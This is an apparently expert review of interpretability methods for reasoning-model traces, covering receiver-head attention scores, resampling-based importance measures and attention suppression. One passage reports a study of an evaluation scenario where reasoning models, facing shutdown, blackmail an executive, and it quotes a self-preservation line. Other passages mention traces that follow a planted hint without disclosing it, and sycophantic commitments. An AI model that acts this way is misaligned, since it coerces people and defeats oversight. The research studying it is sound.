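Bogdan and colleagues ran their traces through base Qwen-14B, the model before its training on R1's output, and identified its receiver heads separately. In the June 2025 text, the highest-scoring sentences get 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, averaged over the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis in each model. Low-scoring sentences get less attention in the reasoning model. Both models read the same words in the same order, so sentence length and position alone can't produce this difference.

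However, the analysis ranks the sentences separately for each model and then compares the top of one list with the top of the other. The result shows that the reasoning model's attention is more sharply peaked, but it does not show whether the peaks fall on the same sentences in both models. The reasoning model also wrote the traces, so the base model was reading text in a style it had not been trained to produce.

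When Bogdan and colleagues repeated the test with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they found no difference from the base model, and they call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous" for that reason. Their introduction still describes the narrowing as a feature of reasoning models in general, which one positive and one null result don't support. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* can't settle the question either, because it compares models from different families. Its author also notes that the differences might come from Gemma-3-4B-IT's instruction tuning, and that the base version of Gemma would have been a cleaner choice.

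### When two models agree

*Hiding in Plain Sight* has a more direct test, although it was designed for another purpose. The paper's defense against copying relies on thought anchors passing from teacher to student during distillation, in which the student model trains on the teacher's traces. The teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both models read the same 128 teacher traces, cut off at 4,096 tokens, and each scored every sentence with its own receiver heads, 24 in the teacher and 6 in the student.

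The paper compares the two sets of scores by Spearman's correlation over all the sentences and by the overlap between the two models' five highest-scoring sentences. This top-five overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the models share three of their five, the two lists contain seven different sentences and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

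| Traces | Student | Spearman correlation with teacher | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Before distillation | .70 | .33 |
| MATH | After distillation | .78 | .41 |
| MMLU | Before distillation | .67 | .23 |
| MMLU | After distillation | .71 | .31 |

Most of the agreement between student and teacher was there before the student trained on any traces, although the paper concludes from the increases that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors. Before that training, the student was a small model from a different company with no reasoning training, and it already ranked the sentences much as the teacher did. On MATH, training raised the overlap from roughly two and a half shared sentences out of five to nearly three.

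The two models' attention scores may agree because of what the sentences say. Some sentences in a trace state a plan or a result that the following text keeps using, and any competent language model may attend to them. In that case the receiver heads find something real, but it is a property of the text as much as of the reasoning model. Position, length and punctuation are also the same or nearly the same for both models, so they could produce agreement even if neither model picks out anything important. It seems most likely that content and position both contribute.

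The procedure scores sentences without subtracting the profile that all heads share, which leaves room for position effects. Averaging over heads then strengthens whatever they share. In the 14B model from the original study, pairs of random heads correlate at .45 in how they score sentences. For two separate groups of k and m heads whose scores all correlate at r, the correlation between the group averages is

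r√(km) / √((1 + (k − 1)r)(1 + (m − 1)r)).

If pairs of heads correlate at r = .45, the average scores of a group of 24 heads and a group of 6 should correlate at about .89. This applies to heads within one model, and two different models would probably agree less. Still, averaged scores can correlate at .70 without special heads.

The procedure gives a score of zero to the last five sentences of every trace because they are too near the end. This may add to the agreement between the models, since both put the same five sentences at the bottom, tied. If the correlation includes these zeros, and nothing in the paper's description of the calculation excludes them, they alone would produce a Spearman correlation of about .10 in a trace of 140 sentences and about .27 in a trace of 50. The zeros hardly affect the top-five overlap, though, which is also far above chance. Two random sets of five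 from 140 sentences would share less than 0.2 sentences on average.

The increase after distillation is harder to attribute to position because the text and the zeros didn't change. The student's attention moved toward the teacher's, but it is unclear whether the student learned this teacher's anchors or just adapted to reasoning traces in general. The paper's table also has no confidence intervals, and the student's scores come from only six heads, which the procedure reselected after training.

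### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to test the position explanation would be to subtract from each sentence's score the average score of sentences at the same point in other traces of similar length. The remainder would show how far the sentence's score differs from what its position predicts. If the teacher's and the untrained student's remainders still correlated at around .70, position would not be the cause of the correlation. If the correlation fell close to zero, position would account for nearly all of it. Also matching sentences on token count and final punctuation mark would control for length and attention sinks.

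A more drastic test would be to shuffle the sentences, run them through both models, and see whether a high score moves with its sentence or stays at its place in the trace. A score that stays comes from position, but one that moves could come from the sentence's content, its length or its colon. Scrambling the words inside each sentence while keeping the punctuation in place would help separate content from the other two. Both versions produce text unlike anything in a model's training, so a fall in the scores might mean only that the model had stopped following the argument. Swapping a few independent lines, such as sentences 24 and 25 of the hexadecimal trace, would disrupt the text less but would move them only a short distance.

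The teacher-student comparison lacks a second student trained on another model's traces. If that student agreed with the original teacher just as well, the gain from .70 to .78 would reflect training on reasoning text in general rather than inheritance from the teacher.

No published study appears to have run any of these controls on receiver-head scores. The closest work is the exploratory checks that Bogdan and colleagues mention without results, and the profile subtraction in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, which is used only to choose heads. The position-matched comparison would need no new model runs, because both groups have already computed the scores it uses.

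## Measuring importance by resampling

Attention scores come from a single pass over a finished trace, so they can't show what the model would have written if a sentence had been different. To find out, Bogdan and colleagues stop the trace at a chosen sentence, run the model from there many times, and count the answers it reaches. They define several such measures, each addressing a weakness in the previous one.

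### Forcing an answer

The simplest measure cuts the reasoning short. After each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues append "Therefore, the final answer is" and open the box that mathematical answers go in, so the model can only fill in an answer. They do this 100 times per sentence. If F[i] is the distribution of answers the model gives right after sentence i, then

forced-answer importance of sentence i = D(F[i − 1] ‖ F[i]),

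where D is the KL divergence. The measure is cheap because each forced answer takes only a few tokens, and earlier studies of reasoning traces relied on the same trick.

However, a forced answer reflects only what the trace has worked out so far. Suppose a sentence starts a calculation that nearly always leads to the right answer. Forced answers stay wrong until the calculation is finished, so the sentence that states the result gets a high score and the one that started the calculation gets almost none. Bogdan and colleagues describe the general problem, in which the model reliably produces a necessary sentence, but only late in the trace. Forced accuracy is then low at every earlier point, so it doesn't show which earlier sentences put the model on the right path.

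### Letting the model finish

The remedy is to let the model complete its reasoning. Let R[i] be the distribution of final answers over 100 rollouts that start right after sentence i. Rollouts that start one sentence earlier keep everything up to sentence i − 1 and let the model write its own sentence in place of sentence i. The comparison gives

resampling importance of sentence i = D(R[i − 1] ‖ R[i]).

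Each batch of rollouts has two uses. For example, the 100 rollouts that start after sentence 12 show what happens when the trace keeps sentence 12 and what happens when the model can replace sentence 13.

For example, suppose the model reaches the right answer in 80% of rollouts that keep a sentence and in 30% of rollouts without it, and that there is only one wrong answer. The importance is

0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) = −0.294 + 0.877 = 0.58 nats,

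a nat being the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The score doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt, so it is best read next to a plot of accuracy, which Bogdan and colleagues also provide.

The formula divides by zero when an answer appears without the sentence but never with it. This can easily happen with 100 rollouts, and the usual fix is to add a small constant to every count. Suppose all 100 rollouts with a sentence reach the answer 19, and the 100 without it split evenly between 19 and 20. Adding 1 to each count gives an importance of 1.6 nats, but adding 0.1 gives 2.8. The scores of the most decisive sentences can therefore depend on the constant chosen, so their ranks are safer to compare than the scores themselves.

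### Counting only real replacements

When the model writes its own version of sentence i, it often writes much the same thing. Those rollouts say little about what would happen without the sentence. Counterfactual importance leaves them out:

counterfactual importance of sentence i = D(R*[i − 1] ‖ R[i]),

where R* counts only the rollouts whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.

Bogdan and colleagues use a separate small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to judge whether a replacement sentence differs from the original. The model turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. The similarity of two sentences with embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when the lists point the same way. A replacement is kept if its similarity to the original is below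 0.8. That threshold is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so the filter removes about half of all rollouts.

The filter can change a score a lot. Suppose 60% of the model's replacements for the sentence that raises accuracy from 30% to 80% are paraphrases that work just as well. Without the filter, accuracy among the replacements is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, and the importance is 0.10, compared with 0.58 with the filter.

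In the June 2025 text, Bogdan and colleagues warn that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps rewriting in similar form. The example suggests that it underestimates them. If paraphrases lead to the same answers as the original, mixing them in always lowers the KL divergence. An overestimate could still come from sampling noise or from paraphrases that behave differently from the original.

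*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) prefers an unfiltered comparison. It defines a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for how much an action improves on the model's average result from the same point. In the example, the average result is 60% and the sentence leads to 80%, so its advantage is 0.2, while the gap between having the sentence and not having it is 0.5. The advantage measures how much luck was involved in writing this sentence at this point, and the filtered comparison measures how much its content matters, so the better choice depends on the purpose. In the paper's own example, a strong model evaluates a Boolean expression correctly from any point in its trace, so no step has any advantage, even if the model could not do without the steps.

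### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how a sentence changes the text that follows. For an early sentence i and a later sentence j in the original trace,

importance(i → j) = M[i] − M*[i − 1],

where M[i] is the share of rollouts keeping sentence i that contain a match for sentence j, and M* is the share among rollouts that replaced sentence i with something different. To look for a match, the program splits a rollout into sentences, embeds each one, and picks the one most similar to sentence j. The match counts if the similarity reaches 0.8, wherever in the rollout the sentence appears.

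Bogdan and colleagues illustrate this with a trace about how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. Sentence 12, which plans to count the 4s in the units place, raises the probability of sentence 16, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. For instance, if the match rate were 40% without the plan, it would be 79% with it.

An effect can also be negative. In sentence 39, the model adds up the 4s and gets 187, which makes a later check of the hundreds place less likely by 0.22, presumably because a finished total gives the model less reason to recheck. Sentence 64, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", makes five later checking sentences more likely by between 0.25 and 0.32. This is one of the study's wrong-answer traces, and the checks did not correct the error. The model had counted 48 page numbers ending in 4 instead of 49, so it got a difference of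 89 instead of 90. In sentence 83, it rechecks the hundreds place, which it had counted correctly.

Some of the reported effects are too small to rely on. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of the difference between two match rates is up to 0.07, and with 50 usable replacements, up to 0.09. An effect of 0.39 is far larger than either error. But Bogdan and colleagues describe sentence 32 of the same trace as getting "sizeable positive influence" from four earlier sentences, with effects of 0.06, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. Each could be mostly noise, and a matrix with thousands of entries will contain many values of this size by chance.

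The June text is also unclear about whether the filter applies here. The formula counts only replacements that differ from the original. The pseudocode in the appendix takes every rollout that starts before sentence i, without checking whether the new sentence is different. If the program follows the pseudocode, paraphrases of sentence i count as removals, and the true effects are larger than the reported ones.

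### Sentence 13 of the hexadecimal trace

In the trace about 66666, the chance of reaching the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model multiplies five digits by four and settles on 20 bits. The model's doubt in sentence 12 doesn't reverse the fall. In sentence 13, the model suggests calculating the decimal value, and the accuracy of the rollouts rises sharply. Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance of any sentence in the trace.

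Forced answering misses sentence 13. At that point the model has only proposed a calculation, and everything it has worked out supports 20. If it has to answer immediately, it will answer 20 both before and after the sentence, so the two distributions barely differ.

The June text lists five of the sentences the model wrote in place of sentence 13:

| Replacement | Final answer in that rollout |
|---|---|
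| "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" | Correct |
| "Let me try converting the number step by step." | Correct |
| "Let me try converting the first few digits to binary" | Wrong |
| "Let me think about the conversion process." | Wrong |
| "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110." | Wrong |

The replacement in the first row is close to a paraphrase of sentence 13, so the similarity filter should discard it. The replacement in the last row includes the leading zero that explains why the answer is 19, and a reader judging the text alone would probably have picked it as the most promising of the five, yet its rollout ended with a wrong answer. Each row shows only one rollout, and another from the same replacement might have ended differently, so the table can't give the success rate of any of these sentences.

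Sentence 14 adopts the idea, but resampling assigns most of the importance to sentence 13 because the comparison for sentence 14 starts from text that already contains the proposal. In general, the first sentence that makes an outcome likely gets a high score. A later sentence that confirms the choice can score low even if the model would have gone wrong with both sentences missing.

### When the context leaves little choice

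Some sentences are overdetermined, meaning that the text before them almost dictates what they say. After sentence 29 of the hexadecimal trace adds the first two terms, sentence 30 almost has to add the third. The model will write nearly the same line in most rollouts, and the filter will discard those rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues find that calculations and restatements of the problem produce fewer different replacements than plans and expressions of doubt do.

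They warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten usable replacements. Accuracy estimated from ten rollouts has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for a hundred. KL divergence adds a bias, because noise can only push it up from zero. If a sentence has no effect and the model chooses between two answers, the estimated importance averages about 0.01 with 100 rollouts on each side and about 0.05 with only ten usable replacements. The bias grows with the number of different answers. Overdetermined sentences, which have few usable replacements, will therefore tend to look more important than they are. Plans and expressions of doubt have plenty of usable replacements, so the bias inflates their estimates less, yet the study still found that they have the highest average counterfactual importance.

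The few replacements that survive the filter may also be unusual. If 95 of 100 rollouts write the correct sum, many of the other five may contain a mistake or an abrupt change of subject. The score then measures what happens when the model does something unusual at that point, rather than whether the sum was needed.

These scores depend on how the embedding model measures similarity. In the table of replacements, converting "the number to decimal" and converting "the first few digits to binary" share most of their wording but led to opposite results. Two lines of arithmetic that differ in a single digit may get almost identical embeddings even though one of them is wrong. *Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads*, a LessWrong post, recomputes counterfactual importance using the language model's own embeddings as well as the sentence-embedding model with the 0.8 threshold.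 Changing the embedding changes which rollouts count as replacements, so scores from the two versions don't measure quite the same thing.

Setting the threshold at the median also makes importance scores harder to compare across datasets. About half the replacements count as different whether the model's continuations vary widely or hardly at all, so the same score can reflect large changes of meaning in one dataset and small ones in another.

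### When the lost content comes back

To measure counterfactual importance, researchers remove a sentence at one place only. If they remove "So, 66666₁₆ is equal to 419,430 in decimal" and the model states the same value two lines later, the answer won't change and the sentence will look unimportant. In their follow-up paper, Macar and colleagues try to measure what happens when the content doesn't reappear.

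Their method resamples repeatedly. It replaces the sentence, searches the new continuation for the sentence most similar to the original, and checks whether the similarity exceeds the threshold. If it does, the method goes to the place where the content came back and resamples from there. It repeats this until the content no longer appears or the number of rounds reaches a limit. The number of rounds the content survives is the sentence's resilience. Macar and colleagues then define

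counterfactual++ importance = D(R**[i − 1] ‖ R[i]),

where R** counts only the rollouts in which nothing similar to sentence i appears at that place or anywhere later. They use a different embedding model, bert-large-nli-stsb-mean-tokens, and again put the threshold at the median.

They applied the measure to a scenario Anthropic researchers devised, in which an AI agent reading company email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, but counterfactual++ importance was clearly higher for sentences that planned what to do. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one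 to four rounds, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. A fall in the blackmail rate from 92% to 90% corresponds to an importance of about 0.0025.

Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements do little to cause the blackmail, and describe this as a null finding from one scenario. The stricter measure separates kinds of sentence that the older one couldn't, but it can mislead because it selects rollouts by what happens after the replacement. In the hexadecimal trace, for example, the rollouts in which the model never mentions 419,430 would include those where it settled on 20 bits straight away. That early decision leads to both the missing number and the wrong answer, but the score would count the wrong answer as an effect of the missing number. A sentence can therefore get a high counterfactual++ score partly because its content tends to appear in rollouts that reach the correct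 answer.

In the same paper, Macar and colleagues also tested whether researchers could save effort by writing the replacement sentences themselves. At the five most important positions in each trace, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or similar ideas. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other traces, or generated by the model's own resampling at that position. The resampled sentences had much larger effects on the final decision, sometimes eliminating blackmail, while the other two kinds mostly had effects near zero.

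The resampled sentences and the others differed less in their immediate effects on the text. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 67.4% of the resampled sentences and after 62.0 to 64.7% of the others. It ignored 11.4% of the resampled sentences and about a quarter of the others. The model apparently often responds to a foreign sentence for a line or two and then resumes what it was doing. Studies that edit traces by hand may therefore underestimate how much a sentence matters.

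### Influence spread over many sentences

Resampling one sentence at a time works best when the answer depends on a few points in the trace. Macar and colleagues show a case where it works less well. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favored option B, and collected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first sentence of each trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, running 100 rollouts each time.

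The share of rollouts reaching the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the trace. Every sentence was slightly biased toward that answer, and the small shifts added up. A list of the most important sentences would be misleading here, because the top sentence might be only slightly more important than the rest and would not reveal the hint that influenced them all.

For small effects like these, the budget for rollouts can go further across many traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, and generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé. They ran only one rollout from each sentence, sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by embedding, and averaged within clusters:

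effect of a cluster = mean change in the probability of "yes" when the model writes one of its sentences.

Since the decision is yes or no, they could use a signed difference instead of KL divergence to show which way each sentence pushes. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified were among the strongest pushes toward "no". The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a "no" 99% of the time, but its effect is tiny because the earlier text has already determined the answer. A cluster's average describes a type of sentence, so it can't show whether a particular sentence was pivotal in its own trace.

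### The cost of rollouts

The average trace in the Bogdan study requires about 14,400 rollouts. If a rollout from a random point runs for half the length of the trace on average, each one takes about 2,100 tokens, and the total is about 30 million, or about 7,200 times the length of the trace itself. All 20 traces would need roughly 600 million tokens. Measuring resilience takes even more, because each round starts new rollouts.

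Macar and colleagues name the compute required as the main limitation of resampling and say the method suits analysis after the fact better than live monitoring. They suggest concentrating rollouts on the positions that need them most. A simple way would be to run ten rollouts per sentence, using about 3 million tokens, and then run the rest only where accuracy seems to jump. This first pass would probably catch a change as sharp as the one at sentence 13, but it would miss changes of a few points and would sometimes lead to extra rollouts where nothing happened.

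*Legibility is Not Interpretability* instead uses more rollouts per step, to measure importance with reasonable statistical power. It also deliberately resamples with the original model. A smaller model would need less compute, but its rollouts would show how the smaller model continues the trace rather than how the original does.

Another approach is to predict the scores with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains probes to predict sentence importance and reports that they do so reliably. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trains probes to detect sentences where a model commits to agreeing with the user. It uses over 200,000 rollouts from four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and its probes reach 74 to 85% balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

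A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but it learns from resampling scores and will reproduce their flaws. If those scores are inflated for overdetermined sentences, the probe's scores will be too. Checking the probe on a new kind of problem also takes another round of rollouts.

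## Testing attention by intervention

Resampling changes the text of a trace but not the attention heads, so it can show that a sentence matters without showing whether attention played a part. To test that, researchers block the model's attention to one sentence, or switch off chosen heads, and see what changes. The attention weights alone aren't enough to tell, for reasons researchers gave in 2019 about much smaller networks.

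### The argument over attention as explanation

Many language models of the late 2010s had one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The attention weights showed how strongly the model attended to each word when it classified a movie review as negative, for example, and researchers often took the heavily weighted words as the reason for the classification. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation on ten datasets covering classification, question answering and natural language inference.

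Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither was reliably true. One of the other measures is how far the prediction moves when a word is deleted. Its average rank correlation with attention (Kendall's, which like Spearman's runs from −1 to 1) was between .05 and .44, depending on the dataset. They also looked for different weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one scathing movie review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste". With weights that emphasized "was" instead, the output stayed at 0.01, a firm negative.

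Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler network that represents each word on its own, and its attention agreed much more closely with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The average correlations ranged from .48 to .84 across datasets in the simple network and from .08 to .47 in the recurrent one. A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbors, so a weight on "was" may reflect information about "waste". Transformers mix even more thoroughly. By a late layer, the tokens of "That seems correct." in the hexadecimal trace can hold results from anywhere earlier, so a head that attends to them may be retrieving information other than those three words.

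Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the search for alternative weights proved little. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for a new set for each text separately. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number can reach that number in many ways, so alternatives are to be expected. Attention could also be one valid explanation without being the only one.

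Wiegreffe and Pinter added baselines that the original experiments lacked. On two news datasets, forcing all the weights to be equal lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by less than .01, so those datasets can't test whether attention explains a model's predictions. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On hospital records coded for diabetes, equal weights lowered F1 from .775 to .706. They then trained whole networks to keep the original predictions while using different, adversarial weights, and passed both sets of weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On movie reviews, that model scored .905 with the original weights, .863 with equal weights and .700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights scored highest on three of the four datasets and tied on the fourth.

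But Wiegreffe and Pinter called the paper's correlation results convincing. Those results are also the most relevant to receiver heads, because a receiver-head score is useful only if it agrees with importance measured in some other way.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to rank inputs when saliency methods are designed to calculate each input's importance to a prediction. For reasoning traces, the main reason is that attention takes less compute. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* did not expect the debate to end soon, but both sides accepted that attention needs to be tested against something else, and the reply made a good case that those tests need their own baselines.

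### Attention suppression

Bogdan and colleagues' most direct test, attention suppression, measures how much each later sentence depends on the model attending to sentence i.

1. A program runs the model over the finished trace and records, at every position, the probability of each possible next token.
2. It runs the model over the same trace again, but blocks all attention from later tokens to the tokens of sentence i, in every layer and every head.
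3. For each later token, it calculates the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. It takes the logarithm of each divergence and averages the logarithms over the tokens of each later sentence.

If P[t] is the model's prediction of token t with full attention and Q[t] is its prediction with sentence i blocked, then

effect(i → j) = the mean of ln D(P[t] ‖ Q[t]) over all tokens t in sentence j.

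Repeating this for every sentence fills a matrix like the one for sentence-to-sentence importance. The text never changes, so the method measures how probable the model's original sentences would be under the intervention, but can't show what the model would have written instead.

Code usually blocks attention before converting the comparison scores to weights, so the remaining weights grow to sum to 1. If a token places 0.7 of its weight on sentence 8 and the program blocks that sentence, every remaining weight more than triples because their total rises from 0.3 to 1. This scaling is exact in the first layer. In later layers, the weights also shift because the earlier layers' outputs have changed.

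Averaging the logarithms of the token divergences, instead of the divergences themselves, affects which sentences stand out. Suppose blocking one sentence lowers the probability of a token in a later three-token sentence from 0.6 to 0.2, with one alternative token taking up the rest. The divergence is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. If the other two tokens have divergences of 0.0001 each, the plain average is 0.13, but the average logarithm is −6.5, which corresponds to a divergence of only 0.0016. If the three tokens of another sentence each have a divergence of 0.01, its average logarithm is −4.6, so it ranks above the first sentence by average logarithm but far below it by plain average. Averaging logarithms keeps one extreme token from dominating a whole row of the matrix, but it also plays down sentences in which the decision depends on a single token, such as the choice between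 "19" and "20".

Suppression needs one extra pass for every blocked sentence, or about 144 passes for an average trace in the study. Those passes cover about 600,000 token positions, roughly a fiftieth of the tokens that resampling would generate. A model also processes existing text much faster than it generates new text.

One of the method's two assumptions is that next-token probabilities capture what a sentence means, which is only partly true. Blocking an earlier sentence might shift probability from "So" to "Therefore", which registers as an effect even though the meaning hasn't changed. Later tokens in a sentence are also often predictable from earlier ones. After "Ah, perhaps because leading", the word "zeros" is close to certain whether or not the model has access to the rest of the trace, so the effect on that token will be small.

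The other assumption is that the model still behaves normally with a sentence blocked. In training, every token could attend to the text before it, so the model was never trained on traces with a sentence blocked. If the program blocks sentence 12, sentence 13 still opens with "Alternatively", but the model can no longer attend to the doubt that sentence 13 responds to. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

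Ablating a component means removing its contribution, and *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measures the component's importance by the best performance the model could have achieved without it. If two replacements for the component both remove its information and one damages the model more, the additional damage comes from the replacement. Some of the divergence recorded under suppression may likewise come from the gap left by blocking a sentence, not from the missing content. One simple check would be to block a sentence with almost no content, such as sentence 1 of the hexadecimal trace ("Hmm, let's see."), and subtract its effects from those of the other sentences.

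### Links in the hexadecimal trace

Bogdan and colleagues applied suppression to the trace about 66666 and singled out five links. Each is a local peak in the matrix, with a higher value than the cells around it.

| Blocked sentence | Later sentence affected |
|---|---|
| 12, which resolves to check the 20-bit answer | 43, "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." |
| 43 | 65, "So, why is there a difference?" |
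| 12 | 66, "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." |
| 32, the last addition, which gives 419,430 | 46, "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| 32 | 59, "That seems correct." |

They interpret the first three links as self-correction, in which the model decides to recheck its answer, gets a conflicting one, and then looks for an explanation. The last two links belong to a smaller loop in which the model computes a value, checks it and confirms it. They tentatively describe the larger pattern as a circuit, which in interpretability means a set of connected parts that together perform a task.

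The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 may only reflect copying. Sentence 12 contains the phrase "leading zero", which doesn't appear again until sentence 66, so blocking sentence 12 removes the only place from which the model could copy those words. The model may be returning to its earlier idea after fifty sentences, which would be a striking case of long-range planning, or the blocking may only make those two words less likely. Replacing sentence 12 and running the model many times would show whether it still reaches the leading-zero explanation. It might well do so, since one of the replacements for sentence 13 already mentions that 6 is 0110 in binary.

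Suppression also understates the importance of anything the model repeats, much as ordinary resampling does. For example, sentence 33 repeats the value 419,430 from sentence 32, so the model can still read the number when the program blocks sentence 32. Blocking sentence 32 still has an effect, but probably a smaller one than if the trace stated the number only once.

Peaks at this distance should also be interpreted carefully because most strong effects are short-range. On legal reasoning, *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* reports that relationships between adjacent sentences dominate the masking results. A link spanning 54 sentences, like the one from sentence 12 to sentence 66, can be a peak within its part of the matrix and still be weak compared with the links between neighboring sentences.

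Bogdan and colleagues note that many of the sentences identified by suppression also get high attention from receiver heads. The overlap in this trace is smaller than that suggests. Of its six high-scoring sentences (20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64), only 46 and 59 appear in the five links. Both appear there as affected sentences, while a receiver-head score measures how much a sentence feeds into later ones. The influencing sentences in those links are 12, 32 and 43, none of which is among the six. Some are close to one of the six, such as 43, which is next to 42, so the two methods may be picking out the same moments in the trace, though not the same sentences in the same role. Over whole traces, the two scores have a weak positive correlation.

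### Removing receiver heads

Suppression blocks attention to one sentence in all heads, so it can't show whether receiver heads play a special role. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by removing those heads and measuring how often the model still solved problems. This test resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights baseline, which also checked whether a model needs a component before anyone interprets it.

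They chose 32 MATH problems that the intact R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved in 10 to 90% of attempts and ran the model sixteen times on each problem in every condition. A run without an answer after 16,384 tokens counted as wrong. (The June 2025 text gives the limit as 2¹⁶, which would be 65,536, but it repeats 16,384 when it reports the results.)

They removed the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest average kurtosis (the receiver heads). As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads from each layer. Without this matching, a random selection would include more heads from early layers, where receiver heads are rarer, and any difference might only reflect the depth of the heads.

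| Heads removed | Share of all 1,920 heads | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 128 | 7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 | 13% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27% | 27.7% | 37.3% |

These figures come from the June 2025 text. The 9.6-point gap at 512 heads is significant (t = 2.55, 31 degrees of freedom, p = .02), which implies a standard error of about 3.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 17 points. Leaving out the unfinished runs gives 29% against 39%, also with p = .02, so the gap doesn't arise only because the damaged model runs past the limit.

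Removing the 512 receiver heads lowers accuracy by 36.4 points, and removing the 512 control heads lowers it by 26.8, about three quarters as much, so most of the damage is not specific to receiver heads. However, the controls included some receiver heads. Some late layers had too few other heads to match the number of receiver heads removed, so Bogdan and colleagues removed the lowest-kurtosis heads in those layers instead. In their example, 24 of the 40 heads in layer 43 are receiver heads, so the control removes the 24 heads with the lowest kurtosis, eight of which are also receiver heads. This overlap makes the two conditions more alike, so the true gap could be somewhat wider.

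The effect of removing receiver heads may grow steadily with the number removed, rather than starting only once a quarter of the network's heads are gone. The gap is 3.9 points at 256 heads and 9.6 at 512, which is close to steady growth. At the same rate, it would be about two points at 128 heads. With only 32 problems, the confidence interval around the baseline accuracy already extends eight points on either side, so a gap that small would be hard to detect. The lack of a visible effect at 128 heads is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

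A bigger problem is that the experiment tests a much larger group of heads than anyone uses to score sentences. The smallest group in the experiment is two to eight times the size of the groups used for scoring, and removing it did not significantly change accuracy. The group that did make a difference includes heads ranked as low as 512th, whose attention may not be unusually concentrated. The result supports the claim that high-kurtosis heads matter more on average than other heads in the same layers, but it is weak evidence about the few dozen heads used to find pivotal sentences.

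The model may tolerate the loss of 128 heads because other heads do the same job. Bogdan and colleagues also suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for the missing heads. They knew of no earlier study that removed heads from a model while it wrote long reasoning traces, so they had no typical number to compare with. Many of the control heads may also do very little. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token of the context contributes little to the model's calculations, so removing it would have almost no effect. If such heads are more common among the controls, the gap reflects a difference between active and inactive heads, regardless of what the active ones do.

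How a head is removed also matters. Setting its output to zero can push later layers into a state that doesn't occur in normal use, which might hurt performance more than replacing the output with its average. The June text doesn't specify which method the experiment used. The experiment removes heads in order of kurtosis, whereas *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads by their contribution to the logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities. Comparing that kind of ranking with the kurtosis ranking on the same problems would show whether concentrated attention is a good guide to which heads a reasoning model needs.

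Even a clean result would not show that receiver heads act through pivotal sentences, because removing heads can also lower accuracy by disrupting the arithmetic, the formatting or the model's memory of the question. The hypothesis is that receiver heads carry information from a few important sentences to the rest of the trace. If so, removing them should change how much those sentences matter.

### Measuring importance again after removing heads

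*Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads* tries to test this. It takes the trace for one problem, number 6481 in the published set of rollouts, and generates new rollouts with R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with the model intact, with 20 receiver heads removed, and with 20 randomly chosen heads removed. It recalculates the counterfactual importance of each sentence in each condition. It reports results separately by behavior label, the category, such as planning or computation, that a language model assigned to each sentence in the original study.

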